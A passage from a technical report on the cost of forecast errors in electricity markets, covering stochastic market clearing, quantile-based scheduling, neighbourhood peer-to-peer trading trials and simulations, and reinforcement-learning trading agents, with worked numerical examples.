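The best amount to schedule can also be above the mean. In one of Morales and Pineda's cases, the slow plant costs 30 dollars and the fast one 35, so the rule gives the 86% quantile, which is 63.5 MW for a 100 MW wind farm with a mean output of 50 MW. Scheduling the mean costs 6,170 dollars an hour, and the best schedule costs 6,095. The 75-dollar saving is only 1.2% of the total, but most of the total pays for fuel that would be needed even with a perfect forecast. With perfect foresight the cost would be 6,000 dollars, so using the distribution removes 44% of the 170 dollars that uncertainty adds.

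This share depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If the wind in the two-plant example were equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60 MW, the cost would be 2,250 euros when scheduling on the mean, 2,200 when scheduling on the one-third quantile, and 1,800 with perfect foresight. Using the distribution would then remove only a ninth of the gap between scheduling on the mean and perfect foresight.

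### Why shared errors are worse

How far the errors of different wind farms cancel depends on how strongly they are correlated. For n farms whose errors each have a standard deviation of σ, and where every pair has correlation ρ,

variance of the total error = n × σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ten farms each have a forecast error with a standard deviation of 10 MW, their total error has a standard deviation of about 32 MW when the errors are independent and 100 MW when they are perfectly correlated. If the cost of correcting an imbalance grows with its square, the correlated errors cost ten times as much on average, even though each farm's forecast is equally accurate in both cases.

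Forecasters are likely to make similar errors because they rely on the same weather data. Estanqueiro, Couto and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the error in wind power forecasts to these data rather than to the statistical methods applied to them, in *New forecast tools to enhance the value of VRE*, a report on variable renewable energy from a European research project. Most global weather models update only every six hours, and forecasts for Europe's day-ahead auction currently use the 00:00 or 06:00 UTC run. If that run predicts a storm two hours too early, every forecast based on it will be wrong in the same direction.

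### Clearing the market over scenarios

In the two-plant example, the operator got a better schedule by considering both wind outcomes. Pritchard, Zakeri and Philpott (2009), in *A single-settlement, energy-only electric power market for unpredictable and intermittent participants*, built an auction that does this for a whole grid. Each plant offers a price for energy scheduled in advance and, if it is flexible, further prices for raising or lowering its output later. The operator supplies a list of scenarios for wind and demand, each with a probability. An optimisation program then chooses the day-ahead schedule, together with the corrections it would make in each scenario, to minimise

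cost of the schedule + average cost of the corrections

This is called stochastic market clearing. Each participant's payment has the same two parts as in an ordinary market, but the day-ahead price reflects the likely corrections. In Morales and Pineda's model, the day-ahead price equals the average price at delivery, so the gap between 30 and 45 euros in the two-plant example would disappear.

In one of Pritchard and colleagues' examples, two wind farms are each equally likely to produce 30, 50, 60, 70 or 90 MW. Their outputs are independent, which gives 25 scenarios. If the operator schedules 60 MW from each, the cheapest plan fills a power line to its limit of 150 MW and leaves only 5 MW of cheap hydropower in reserve. If one farm then produces 70 MW and the other 50, the total still matches the schedule, but the full line may keep the extra wind from replacing the missing wind. Scheduling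 over all 25 scenarios leaves the line 5 MW below its limit and keeps more of the cheap hydropower in reserve.

*Electricity market clearing with improved dispatch of stochastic production* (Morales González, Zugno and colleagues, 2014) compares costs in a small system with 170 MW of demand. Wind supplies 50 MW with 60% probability and 10 MW otherwise. An inflexible plant produces at 30 dollars per MWh and a flexible one at 35, and cutting off customers costs 200 dollars per MWh. The table adds the cost under perfect foresight, calculated from the same data.

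| Method | Wind scheduled | Average cost | Share of the cost of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual auction, mean forecast | 34 MW | 3,720 dollars | 0% |
| Usual auction, improved wind schedule | 30 MW | 3,520 dollars | 31% |
| Clearing over scenarios | 10 MW | 3,184 dollars | 84% |
| Perfect foresight | 10 or 50 MW | 3,080 dollars | 100% |

Clearing the market on the mean forecast leaves the flexible plant out of the schedule. When the wind is low, that plant can supply only 20 of the missing 24 MW, so customers go without the other 4 MW. When the wind is high, 16 MW is wasted because there is no flexible output to reduce. Clearing the market over scenarios schedules 40 MW from the flexible plant, even though the inflexible one is cheaper and has spare capacity. If the wind is high, the flexible plant reduces its output and avoids most of its cost.

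Morales González and colleagues then ran the three methods on a standard test grid with 24 nodes and a demand of 2,000 MW, raising the forecast wind output from about 20% to 45% of demand. Costs under the mean forecast began to diverge from those under the other two methods at a wind share of about 38%, or about 33% when the correlation between the two wind farms was raised from 0.35 to 0.75. At still higher shares, adding wind farms made the system more expensive to run under the mean forecast, but not under the other two methods.

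Those percentages apply to a single period on one test grid, without intraday trading. The breaking point depends on how much flexible capacity a grid has, so the percentages should not be read as limits for real countries.

### The objections to scenario-based clearing

A plant can lose money by following the schedule. In the small system, the flexible plant sells 40 MWh in advance at 30 dollars per MWh, although each MWh costs 35 dollars to produce. It loses 200 dollars when the wind is low and gains 173 when the wind is high, for an average profit of 24. On the larger grid, at a wind share of 38%, four flexible plants that Morales González and colleagues examined each lost money between 71% and 81% of the time. The losses averaged only 11 to 18 dollars, and all four plants were profitable on average. But the system relies on these plants for corrections, and their owners may decide that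 being flexible is not worth the risk.

Flexible plants would also give up a large income if the market were cleared over scenarios. With the mean forecast, the flexible plant in the small system earned 1,320 dollars on average, because the price rose to 200 dollars whenever customers were cut off. The wind farm lost 900 dollars on average, but made a profit of 916 dollars when the market was cleared over scenarios. *On Stochastic Auctions in Risk-Averse Electricity Markets With Uncertain Supply* (2018) points out that, in theory, the system is almost certain to save money in the long run, but not every participant is guaranteed to gain.

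Someone also has to supply the probabilities. Pritchard and colleagues explain that wind farm owners can't just submit their own forecasts, because separate forecasts contain no information about how the farms' errors are related. The operator needs scenarios for the whole system, and participants may not trust probabilities they don't control. Poor probabilities can be worse than none. If the operator in the two-plant example puts the chance of low wind at 20% when it is really 50%, the slow plant seems worth running at only 40 MW, and the average cost is 3,000 euros, 300 more than scheduling on the mean.

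Finally, the prices are hard to explain. In another example from Pritchard and colleagues, power costs 20 dollars at one end of a line and 12.40 at the other, although the line is only a third full, and the power flows from the expensive end to the cheap one. The prices differ this way because there is a 40% chance that demand will shift, reversing the flow and filling the line. A trader who sees only the day-ahead schedule would expect an easy profit from sending more power the other way. The operator loses 7.60 dollars on the day-ahead trades and recovers it only if demand shifts, so it needs a financial reserve.

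### Can the losses be avoided?

Kazempour, Pinson and Hobbs (2018), in *A Stochastic Market Design With Revenue Adequacy and Cost Recovery by Scenario*, designed a market-clearing method in which every generator covers its operating costs and the market operator never runs a deficit, whichever scenario occurs. These guarantees generally make the system more expensive to run. One group of participants has to pay more so that the others break even, and the day-ahead price may no longer match the average price at delivery. They recommended the design for studying these trade-offs rather than for running a real market, and noted that no market had yet adopted a stochastic clearing design.

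Ariyarathne and Gangammanavar (2023) later proposed a pricing method that also covers generators' costs in every scenario but requires the operator to break even only in the long run. This moves some of the risk from plant owners to the operator, who can spread it over many days.

Hübner (2026), in *On the Design of Stochastic Electricity Auctions*, proposes a different auction, in which each contract would cover delivery at a certain time and place only if a certain state of the weather occurs. The buyer would pay in advance whether or not it occurs. Suppose a contract for high wind costs 10 euros per MWh and one for low wind costs 20. A wind farm that expects to produce 10 MWh in high wind and 5 in low wind can sell exactly those amounts, for 200 euros in total.

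Traders in such an auction use their own probabilities, so the operator does not have to supply any. They also choose how much risk to take. In Hübner's example, a plant with costs of 30 euros per MWh can sell 10 MWh for delivery if wind is high and 20 MWh if it is low, for an average profit of 50 euros and a possible loss of 100. An owner unwilling to risk a loss can sell 10 MWh for each state and break even. The auctioneer still has to decide what counts as high wind, and Hübner proposes an optimisation method for setting the boundaries between states. With only a few states, a farm's output would still vary within each one, so some imbalances would remain.

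### Improving the schedule within the usual auction

Scenario-based clearing decides the day-ahead schedule and the later corrections together, while existing markets clear the two stages separately. *Optimizing Bidding Curves for Renewable Energy in Two-Settlement Electricity Markets* (2025) gives this mismatch as a reason to improve renewable plants' offers rather than change the auction.

For the improved schedule in the table above, the operator calculates before the auction which quantity of wind would lead to the lowest average cost, given that the auction will then accept the cheapest offers as usual. In the small system, this is 30 MW instead of the mean of 34 MW. The inflexible plant then produces 4 MW more, just enough to avoid cutting off customers when the wind is low. The flexible plant covers its costs in both scenarios. Because the auction still accepts the cheapest offers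 first, it can't schedule the flexible plant ahead of the cheaper inflexible one, so the method achieves less than half the saving of scenario-based clearing.

*A Scalable Bilevel Framework for Renewable Energy Scheduling* (2022) reports that this kind of schedule never has a higher expected cost than scheduling on the mean, or a lower one than clearing over scenarios. *Setting Reserve Requirements to Approximate the Efficiency of the Stochastic Dispatch* (2018) instead adjusts the reserves that the operator must buy in each zone, and also leaves the merit order intact. Someone must still supply the scenarios for both methods.

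Traders might do some of this work themselves. In the two-plant example, a trader who bought at the day-ahead price of 30 euros per MWh and sold at delivery for an average of 45 would gain an average of 15 euros per MWh. These purchases would add to day-ahead demand and raise the slow plant's schedule from 60 MW towards 80, where the saving is greatest. Some US markets, including California's, allow traders who own no plants to make such trades, known as virtual bidding. German rules forbid deliberate imbalances, so market participants there cannot use this strategy.

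Morales and Pineda tested virtual bidding by an ideal trader who knows the exact distribution of prices. The bidding cut the excess cost from 1.2% to zero in one case, from 0.9% to 0.2% in another, and from 0.6% to 0.5% in a third. In a fourth case, which they consider rare, it slightly raised the system's cost. Equal average prices in the two markets therefore do not guarantee the lowest cost.

### Training the forecast on system cost

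Another option is to train the forecasting model to reduce total cost instead of squared error. Training would simulate the day-ahead auction with the forecast, simulate the corrections with the actual output, and adjust the model based on the resulting total cost. *Optimizing Bidding Curves for Renewable Energy in Two-Settlement Electricity Markets* mentions recent research that builds the cost of errors into forecasts to coordinate the two market stages better.

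In the two-plant example, such a model would learn to forecast 20 MW of wind. This is still a point forecast, so the usual auction could use it without changes, and it would achieve the full saving by cutting the cost from 2,700 to 2,400 euros.

However, a cost-trained forecast is only right for the costs it was trained on. Suppose the fast plant's cost falls from 90 to 50 euros. The best schedule now assumes 60 MW of wind and costs 2,200 euros on average. Scheduling the mean costs 2,300 euros, and scheduling the old cost-trained forecast of 20 MW costs 2,400. An operator with a probabilistic forecast could simply recalculate the best quantile.

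### Forecast errors in a model of the German market

Estanqueiro and colleagues simulated Germany's 2019 day-ahead market with AMIRIS, an agent-based model in which separate pieces of software represent traders and other market participants. The traders offered their forecast of onshore wind output as if it were certain. They compared perfect forecasts with two kinds of imperfect ones in the simulation. The first was a realistic series that usually fell slightly short of actual output but sometimes exceeded it by a lot. The second had normally distributed errors, without the extreme misses.

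| Forecast | Fall in yearly profit of onshore wind operators | Balancing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic series | about 700 million euros (8%) | about 175 million euros |
| Normally distributed errors | about 435 million euros (5%) | about 115 million euros |

Most of the lost profit in the realistic case came from support payments, which fell by about 580 million euros. The traders sold about 6% less wind energy in the day-ahead market than with perfect forecasts, so prices rose. Support in the model covers the gap between the market value of wind power and its full cost, so higher prices reduced the payments. This saved money for whoever funds the support, while electricity buyers paid more. The fall in profit is therefore a poor measure of what the errors cost the market as a whole.

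The balancing costs are closer to a real cost, but the model probably overstates them. It has no intraday market, and it charges operators for balancing when they produce more than forecast, although a surplus normally earns them some money. Estanqueiro and colleagues call the errors largely hypothetical and treat the realistic series as an upper limit. Every trader in the simulation relied on a point forecast, so the results don't show how much a probabilistic forecast would have saved.

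## Simulations and small trials of neighbourhood markets

Forecasts for a single home are poor, and a household that misses its forecast usually has to trade the difference with an electricity supplier, at worse prices than its neighbours offer. Few neighbourhood markets exist, so most of the evidence comes from simulations that replay recorded meter data.

### Point forecasts in a simulated auction

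Designs for local markets often assume that accurate household forecasts are available. *Forecasting in Blockchain-Based Local Energy Markets* (Kostmann and Härdle, 2019) tested this assumption with German smart-meter data from 2017. The simulated market had 88 consumers and six, seven or nine prosumers, to simulate different levels of local supply. Every 15 minutes, each household submitted an order with a quantity and a price limit, and an auction set a single price. The price limits were random numbers between the energy utility's buying price of 12.31 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and its selling price of 28.69 cents.

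Consumers had to order electricity before they knew how much they would use. Kostmann and Härdle considered only methods that give point forecasts. They trained two, a neural network and a linear regression that discards weak predictors, on the first nine months of the year and tested them on the last three. The regression used the household's previous week of consumption. Its median error across households was 17%, compared with 22% for the neural network and 28% for repeating the last value.

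After each period, a household that had ordered too much sold the excess to the utility at 12.31 cents, and one that had ordered too little bought the rest from the utility at 28.69 cents. The table shows the average consumer's bill for the three months.

| Local supply | Auction price, exact orders | Auction price, forecast orders | Bill, exact orders | Bill, forecast orders | Bill without a local market |
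|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 24.64 cents | 24.61 cents | 439.26 euros | 457.94 euros | 459.83 euros |
| Ample | 12.50 cents | 12.49 cents | 200.75 euros | 226.61 euros | 459.83 euros |
| Scarce | 25.68 cents | 25.69 cents | 451.60 euros | 470.69 euros | 459.83 euros |

Forecast errors barely changed the auction price, but settling them was expensive. Kostmann and Härdle report an average loss of 4.8% with balanced supply, 13.75% with ample supply and 4.76% with scarce supply. Percentages calculated from the average bills are slightly lower, probably because the published figures are averages of the households' individual percentages.

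With ample supply, local electricity was so cheap that every consumer still paid less than without the market, despite forecast errors. With balanced supply, the errors cancelled almost all of the average saving, and 56 of the 88 consumers paid less. With scarce supply, only three did.

The simulation used forecasts only for consumption, and prosumers sold exactly the surplus their meters had recorded. In a real market, errors in the solar forecasts would cause further losses. The simulation also left out taxes and grid fees, which make up a large part of a household's bill.

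### Ordering too much and ordering too little

A consumer who orders 1 kWh too much loses the difference between the price paid and 12.31 cents. One who orders 1 kWh too little loses the difference between 28.69 cents and the price they would have paid. These two costs are rarely equal, so the newsvendor rule also applies to buyers. The best quantile of consumption to order equals the cost of ordering too little divided by the sum of the two costs.

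The next table shows the results of applying the rule to the average prices in the simulation. When local supply ran short, these averages were slightly higher than the auction prices because consumers bought part of their orders from the utility.

| Local supply | Average price paid | Cost of ordering 1 kWh too much | Cost of ordering 1 kWh too little | Best quantile to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
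| Balanced | 27.31 cents | 15.00 cents | 1.38 cents | 8% |
| Ample | 12.51 cents | 0.20 cents | 16.18 cents | 99% |
| Scarce | 28.08 cents | 15.77 cents | 0.61 cents | 4% |

When supply is ample, a household should order close to the most it might use, since reselling the excess costs almost nothing. When supply is scarce, it should order only what it is nearly certain to use, such as the electricity for its fridge and standby devices. The simulated households ordered the amount in their point forecast in all three cases.

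The published averages are consistent with forecasts that overshot by a total of about 110 kWh per household and undershot by about 155 kWh, out of roughly 1,600 kWh consumed. At the costs in the table, ordering too little caused almost all of the loss when supply was ample, while ordering too much caused most of the loss in the other two cases.

Households could have avoided some of this loss without a better forecast. When supply was scarce, the average household that ordered its point forecast paid 470.69 euros, while one that ordered nothing and bought everything from the utility would have paid 459.83. Forecast errors cost the average household 19.09 euros, and at least 10.86 of this, the difference between the two bills, came from how it used the forecast.

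Kostmann and Härdle did not test orders based on quantiles, so it is unclear how much more a household could have recovered. The gain would probably shrink if everyone ordered this way. For example, if all 88 consumers ordered close to their maximum, they could turn ample supply into a shortage and raise the price.

Much of the loss was also a transfer to the utility. Suppose one household uses 1 kWh less than it ordered and its neighbour uses 1 kWh more. The utility buys the first household's excess for 12.31 cents and sells it to the neighbour for 28.69 cents, although no power station has to change its output. With balanced supply, the 88 consumers together paid about 1,640 euros more because of their errors, while the neighbourhood's physical exchange with the grid stayed the same. Some of that money might cover the utility's own balancing costs, which the simulation did not include.

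### Prices that depend on the forecast

Some local markets have no auction and calculate prices from the ratio of local supply to local demand. If G is the price of electricity from the grid, F is the price the grid pays for surplus, and R is the ratio, then for R between 0 and 1

selling price = G × F / ((G − F) × R + F)

buying price = R × selling price + (1 − R) × G

The selling price falls from G to F as local supply grows. The buying price is an average of the local selling price and the grid price, weighted by how much electricity comes from each, so buyers' payments exactly cover the sellers' income and the purchases from the grid. When R is above 1, both prices equal F.

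Suppose the grid sells electricity at 20 cents per kWh and buys it at 5 cents, and the neighbourhood needs 10 kWh. Its panels have 5 kWh to sell, but the forecast was 8 kWh.

| Quantity used to set the price | Ratio | Sellers receive | Buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual supply, 5 kWh | 0.5 | 8.0 cents per kWh | 14.0 cents per kWh |
| Forecast supply, 8 kWh | 0.8 | 5.9 cents per kWh | 8.7 cents per kWh |

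If the market sets its prices from the forecast and applies them to the metered amounts, the buyers pay 87 cents in total instead of 140. The sellers receive 29 cents instead of 40. The market operator still has to buy 5 kWh from the grid for 100 cents, and ends up 42 cents short.

The buyers' gain of 53 cents equals the combined loss of the sellers and the operator, so the error only moved money between them. It would create a real cost if the low price persuaded someone to run a tumble dryer when the extra electricity had to come from an expensive power station.

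How much a forecast error changes the price depends on the ratio of local supply to demand. If the forecast puts the ratio at 0.1 when it is really 0, the selling price is 4.6 cents too low and the buying price only 0.5 cents too low. If the forecast puts it at 1 when it is really 0.9, the selling price is 0.4 cents too low and the buying price 1.9 cents too low. Errors therefore hurt sellers most when local supply is scarce, while buyers are more exposed when supply nearly meets demand.

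Sellers can overestimate their income from a point forecast even when it gives the correct mean supply. Suppose supply is equally likely to be 2 or 8 kWh. At the mean of 5 kWh, the price would be 8 cents per kWh and the sellers would earn 40 cents. But the price is lower when they have more to sell, so they would earn 12.5 cents per kWh on 2 kWh and 5.9 cents per kWh on 8 kWh, for an average income of only 36 cents.

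Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the economic impact of forecasting errors in Peer-to-Peer energy trading*, compared three pricing mechanisms mathematically and introduced the bill deviation index to measure the financial impact of forecasting errors. They found that these errors can change bills significantly. The size of the change depends on the pricing mechanism, how strongly its price responds to quantity, the cost of balancing, and the relation between supply and demand.

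This helps explain why consumers in the German simulation lost money even though the auction price hardly moved. Their losses came from the gap between the utility's two tariffs. Under ratio pricing, by contrast, a forecast error can change the price of every kilowatt-hour in the neighbourhood, including those that households forecast correctly.

### Shared batteries and day-ahead plans

A battery might reduce the effect of forecast errors by storing an unexpected surplus. *An Incentive-compatible Energy Trading Framework for Neighborhood Area Networks* (Mediwaththe, Shaw and colleagues, 2020) simulated 40 Australian households and a shared 80 kWh battery on a typical spring day. A retailer decided a day ahead how much each participating household would trade with the battery and how much with the grid.

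Mediwaththe and colleagues raised the average forecast error from 0 to 50%, with 60% of households participating. The community's daily cost rose from 1,020 to 1,319 Australian cents, while the average participant's bill stayed at about 108 cents. They report that the community's cost rose by nearly 15 cents for every 5 percentage points of error, but the two totals imply about 30 cents.

"Community cost" is a slightly misleading name, because it adds up the costs of the battery owner, the participants and the retailer, and counts payments from the other households as income. Mediwaththe and colleagues attribute most of the increase to lower retailer revenue from those other households. That part of the increase was a saving for those households, so the neighbourhood as a whole did not necessarily pay more for its electricity.

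The type of error may also have helped the participants. The simulation added white noise to the forecasts, so the error in one half-hour was independent of the error in the next, and many errors cancelled over a day. A real forecast that misses a bank of cloud can be wrong in the same direction all afternoon, which may leave a battery empty or full. *Competitive Energy Trading Framework for Demand-side Management in Neighborhood Area Networks* (2015), an earlier study of a shared battery, used the same kind of noise and found even smaller effects. A 50% error reduced the average household's saving only from 11.95% to 11.84%.

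Better forecasts had a clearer effect when households negotiated directly. *Incorporating forecasting and peer-to-peer negotiation frameworks into a distributed model predictive control* (2021) simulated trading between homes with batteries over seven days. Across 74 scenarios, the total cost was 1,721 pounds with a naive forecast, 1,653 with a seasonal statistical model and 1,628 with perfect knowledge. The statistical model achieved 73% of the saving possible with perfect knowledge. All three were point forecasts, so a probabilistic forecast might have saved some of the remaining 25 pounds.

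*Identifying the impact of forecast errors and flexibility preferences in decision support* (Lukianykhin and Shendryk, 2025) studies planning by individual prosumers rather than trade between them. It uses hourly Estonian data from 2021 to 2023. Each day, a program chose when to buy from the grid, charge the battery and sell solar energy over the next 24 hours. The program could also move some consumption to cheaper hours, as long as the daily total stayed the same.

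The program treated its forecasts as exact. Lukianykhin and Shendryk then added random errors of up to 75% in either direction, with an average size of 37.5%. They charged any unplanned purchase at the day's highest price. The table shows the median daily saving for a group of households with a 20 kWh battery.

| Consumption the program could shift in each hour | Saving with perfect forecasts | Saving with errors of up to 75% |
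|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | −1.4% |
| 25% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 9.8% |
| 75% | 24.8% | 16.2% |

Savings fell roughly linearly as forecast errors grew. The most flexible households lost the most percentage points, but their savings were larger to begin with, and they still saved money on almost 90% of days. On more than half of the days, the least flexible households did worse than they would have with no plan.

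The penalty in this test makes buying exactly the forecast amount a poor choice. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour now and 40 cents at the day's peak. Each kilowatt-hour a household is short costs it an extra 30 cents, while each one it doesn't need wastes 10 cents, so it should buy enough to cover its needs with 75% probability. Lukianykhin and Shendryk did not try this, so part of the decline in the table comes from ignoring uncertainty.

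A simpler safeguard is to add a fixed margin to the point forecast. In a simulated community of ten households with a shared battery, Moosbrugger and colleagues required the grid to supply at least 15% of the forecast load. Without this rule, the battery might discharge more energy than the households used, and the excess would flow into the grid. But the margin is the same percentage however uncertain the forecast is. A probabilistic forecast would let the planner use a small margin on a quiet night and a larger one on an unpredictable evening.

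### A week of trading in Porto

A small trial in Porto, Portugal, used live meter readings instead of recorded data. For a week, software in five small offices and three homes forecast each building's consumption and any solar output an hour ahead, then bought or sold the difference in an auction. The homes had no solar panels, and no power lines connected them directly to the offices, so the trading was virtual.

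The software ran every auction four times, each with a different forecasting method. Although the methods' errors differed widely, trading reduced the average building's energy cost by 10.2% with the simplest method, which adjusted an average of the last ten days, and by 10.9% with the best one. No one ran the auction with perfect forecasts, so the trial does not show how much the errors cost in total.

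Savings also varied widely between buildings, from 0.2% to 57% under the best method. The offices with the most surplus solar energy gained the most. One office, which had an unpredictable number of workers, saved more with the simplest method than with the best one.

The two main sellers sometimes sold energy that they then had to buy back. This happened 44 times with the simplest method, 21 times with the most cautious one and 25 times with the one that had the highest average saving. With that last method, one seller made one more mistaken sale than with the most cautious one, but sold 96% of its surplus to neighbours instead of 88%. As in the newsvendor problem, avoiding every shortfall would have meant missing too many profitable sales.

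### Pooling households and their bills

Household forecasts are hard to improve, so several researchers have tried to change the rules that make errors expensive. One option is to let households trade as a group. By Sevlian and Rajagopal's formula, ten similar homes would together have about a third of one home's relative error if their habits were independent. *The Impact of Smart Grid Prosumer Grouping on Forecasting Accuracy* (2013) tested groups in a local market with two simple forecasting methods. Even small groups had lower errors, and joining one helped highly unpredictable households reduce their costs.

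Pooling helps less with solar output because neighbours' errors cancel far less. The group also has to decide who pays for the errors that remain.

Madhusudan, Zobiri and Mustafa compared several ways of doing this without requiring households to trade together in *Billing Models for Peer-to-Peer Electricity Trading Markets with Imperfect Bid-Offer Fulfillment*. Suppose the local price is 12 cents, the supplier sells at 20 cents and buys at 5, and one household uses 1 kWh more than it ordered while another uses 1 kWh less. If each household settles its own deviation with the supplier, the first pays 20 cents and the second receives 5. If the market pools the deviations first, the first household buys the second one's unused energy at 12 cents, and the two households together gain the 15 cents that the supplier would have kept as its margin.

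The market can pool the errors of consumers and prosumers separately or together. If it pools them together and the neighbourhood ends up short, the consumers who used more than they ordered share the shortage equally. This can be unfair, and a household that can pass on most of the cost of its errors has less reason to forecast carefully. Suppose the prosumers deliver what they promised, consumer A uses 3 kWh more than it ordered, B uses 1 kWh more and C uses 2 kWh less. The shortage is 2 kWh, so A and B each buy 1 kWh from the supplier at the higher price, although A's error was three times as large. If the market pools consumers separately, A and B split C's unused 2 kWh equally and each cover the rest of their own error, so A buys 2 kWh from the supplier and B buys nothing.

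Madhusudan and colleagues simulated 15 households over 12 hourly periods and found little difference between the billing rules for sharing the cost. Adding a second local market, where households could trade after their first bids failed, had a much larger effect, doubling the average prosumer's income compared with selling only to the supplier. That gain came mainly from more local trade. The test was short and used randomly generated data, so it can't settle which billing rule is best.

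Billing by deviation requires detailed data on what each household ordered and used in every period. Madhusudan, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Privacy-preserving Billing Models for Peer-to-Peer Electricity Trading Markets*, warn that such data can reveal when people are at home, and even hint at their religion or health. They propose a system that calculates bills from encrypted data, so that only the household can read the result. In a test with 100 households, the system produced the bills within about three seconds. Pooled billing can therefore preserve privacy, although the system does not reduce the forecast errors.

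### Trading later, or after the fact

Kostmann and Härdle suggest shortening the trading period from 15 minutes to 3, because forecasts are usually more accurate when they look less far ahead. They did not test this, and shorter periods also give timing errors less chance to cancel out. If someone switches a 2-kilowatt oven on and off three minutes later than forecast, a 15-minute meter reading may still match the forecast. Three-minute readings would be 0.1 kWh too low in one period and 0.1 kWh too high in another, and the household would pay for both errors. Shorter periods therefore help only if the gain in forecast accuracy outweighs this loss of averaging.

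A more radical change is to trade after consumption, once the meters have recorded the amounts. Households would submit only price limits, and the market would match them with the electricity they had produced and used. Household forecast errors would then cost nothing in the local market. Kostmann and Härdle also discuss a compromise, in which households still bid forecast quantities but settle on the metered ones. They warn that this might encourage false bids, since households would not have to honour the quantities they bid.

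In a year-long trial in Walenstadt, Switzerland, households traded metered amounts of electricity. *Quartierstrom* (Ableitner, Meeuw et al., 2019) describes a market of 37 households, 27 of them prosumers, with 280 kW of solar panels and 80 kWh of batteries. Households set price limits on a website, and smart meters added the quantities. According to Tiefenbeck (2019), each bid contained the load measured over the previous 15 minutes. The auction matched the lowest offers with the highest bids, and each pair traded at the midpoint of their limits. The local utility bought any surplus and supplied any shortfall at its existing tariffs.

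Tiefenbeck reports that from January to March 2019, the households used 72% of their solar energy locally and met 26% of their demand with it. Over the whole year, purchases of local solar power almost doubled and covered about 33% of demand, according to pv Europe's *Field test Switzerlands first local electricity market concluded*. Part of this increase may come from accounting, since surplus solar power flows to nearby users whether or not a market records a sale.

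The trial shows that a local market can operate without household forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that such a market pays for itself. Participants paid a reduced grid fee for local electricity, and the research budget covered the difference because Swiss law did not yet allow such a tariff. The project's press release, Quartierstrom (2020), reports that participants were reluctant to pay more for local power. In the follow-up project, software sets the prices, according to EM-Power's *Field Test of the First Local Electricity Market Successfully Completed*.

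Settling on metered amounts leaves the neighbourhood's demand just as hard to predict, and the utility still has to forecast it and buy the electricity in advance. The utility can probably do this more cheaply than 37 separate households, because it serves many more customers. But households learn the exact price only after they have used the electricity, so they have less opportunity to respond to it.

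### Rewarding households for keeping their promises

Other designs keep the advance commitment and pay households to meet it. In the market that Horta, Kofman and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time enforcement of local energy market transactions respecting distribution grid constraints*, simulated, households agree to trades an hour ahead. Just before each ten-minute period, they update their forecasts and decide how much of the error to absorb with their batteries. The grid operator pays

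reward = R − a × (actual exchange − promised exchange)²

where R is the full reward and a sets how quickly it shrinks. A large enough deviation turns the reward into a penalty.

Batteries wear out with use, so absorbing the whole error is not always worthwhile. Suppose the error left to the grid costs a times its square, and wear costs b times the square of the extra energy that passes through the battery. Ignoring the electricity price, the cheapest choice is to absorb a share a/(a + b) of the error. If a is three times b, the battery covers three-quarters of the error and the grid covers the rest.

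The battery also needs spare capacity for corrections. Horta and colleagues keep it between 25% and 75% full in hour-ahead trading and let corrections take it anywhere from 10% to 90%. In their simulations, voltages and currents stayed within the grid's limits, but the household cannot trade with this fixed reserve even on days when its forecast is very certain. A probabilistic forecast could be used to set the reserve each day.

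### Buying a better forecast

Households could also buy forecasts of their own solar or wind output. In *Forecast Trading as a Means to Reach Social Optimum*, Shilov, Le Cadre and colleagues combined a peer-to-peer market with a second market where prosumers buy these forecasts. The community can also trade with a retailer, whose prices are worse at delivery than a day ahead.

Suppose the retailer sells at 20 cents a day ahead and 30 at delivery, and buys at 8 cents a day ahead and 5 at delivery. A household that still needs electricity should buy more in advance as long as the chance of a later shortage is above

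(20 − 5)/(30 − 5) = 60%

A household short of energy should therefore count on the 60% quantile of its panels' output. A household with energy to spare should count on only the 12% quantile, (8 − 5)/(30 − 5), and sell what is left of that amount after covering its own demand. In both cases, a new forecast is valuable only if it improves the household's estimate of the quantile it uses.

A quantile estimate closer to the true value can still lead to higher costs. Suppose the true 60% quantile is 3 kWh. Output has a 40% chance of falling between 2 and 3 kWh and a 10% chance of falling between 3 and 4.5 kWh, and is spread evenly within each range. A household that relies on 2 kWh loses 5 cents on average compared with the best choice, while one that relies on 4.5 kWh loses 1.9 cents. Buying a forecast that moves the estimate from 4.5 to 2 kWh would therefore raise the household's expected costs.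 Shilov and colleagues derived conditions that rule out such cases. A forecast that moves the estimate closer to the true quantile without passing it always reduces the expected cost.

They also proved that if all prosumers share their forecasts with the market operator, the peer-to-peer market reaches the lowest total cost for the community. The result is theoretical and assumes that the households' outputs are independent, which is doubtful for solar panels on the same street. A forecast is also worth buying only if it saves more than its price. With only a few cents at stake per household in each period, a forecast seller would probably need to serve many homes with the same weather data.

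## Experiments with trading agents and controllers

Household trading software can use a planner or a learning agent. A planner calculates the cheapest schedule from a forecast, as the program in the Estonian simulation did. A learning agent tries actions and gradually favours those that worked well. A planner that receives only a point forecast has no basis for keeping energy in reserve, but a learning agent may still learn to be cautious because forecast errors raise its costs during training.

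### How an agent learns to trade

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation (the state), chooses an action, and receives a reward. It repeats this many thousands of times and tries to maximise the total reward over time. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the total future reward of each action in each state.

Suppose an agent estimates that charging the battery in the afternoon is worth 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. It charges, pays 10 cents, and reaches the evening, when it values the stored energy at 40 cents. Charging therefore seems to have been worth 30 cents, and the agent moves its estimate part of the way there:

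new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 1, the estimate rises from 20 to 21 cents.

Storing these estimates in a table is practical only when there are few states. Seven measurements with only ten levels each would require ten million rows for every action. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for new states from similar ones.

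These estimates average over everything that happened in training, including the forecast's errors. Suppose a solar plant has two equally common kinds of day. On calm days its output is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 6 MWh, and on unsettled days anywhere from 0 to 10. The point forecast is 5 MWh on both. As in the earlier example of dual pricing, a surplus costs 20 euros per MWh and a shortfall costs 50.

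| How the seller decides | Sold on calm days | Sold on unsettled days | Average cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the point forecast as certain | 5 MWh | 5 MWh | 52.5 euros |
| Learns from experience with the point forecast | 4.29 MWh | 4.29 MWh | 47.1 euros |
| Uses the distribution | 4.57 MWh | 2.86 MWh | 42.9 euros |

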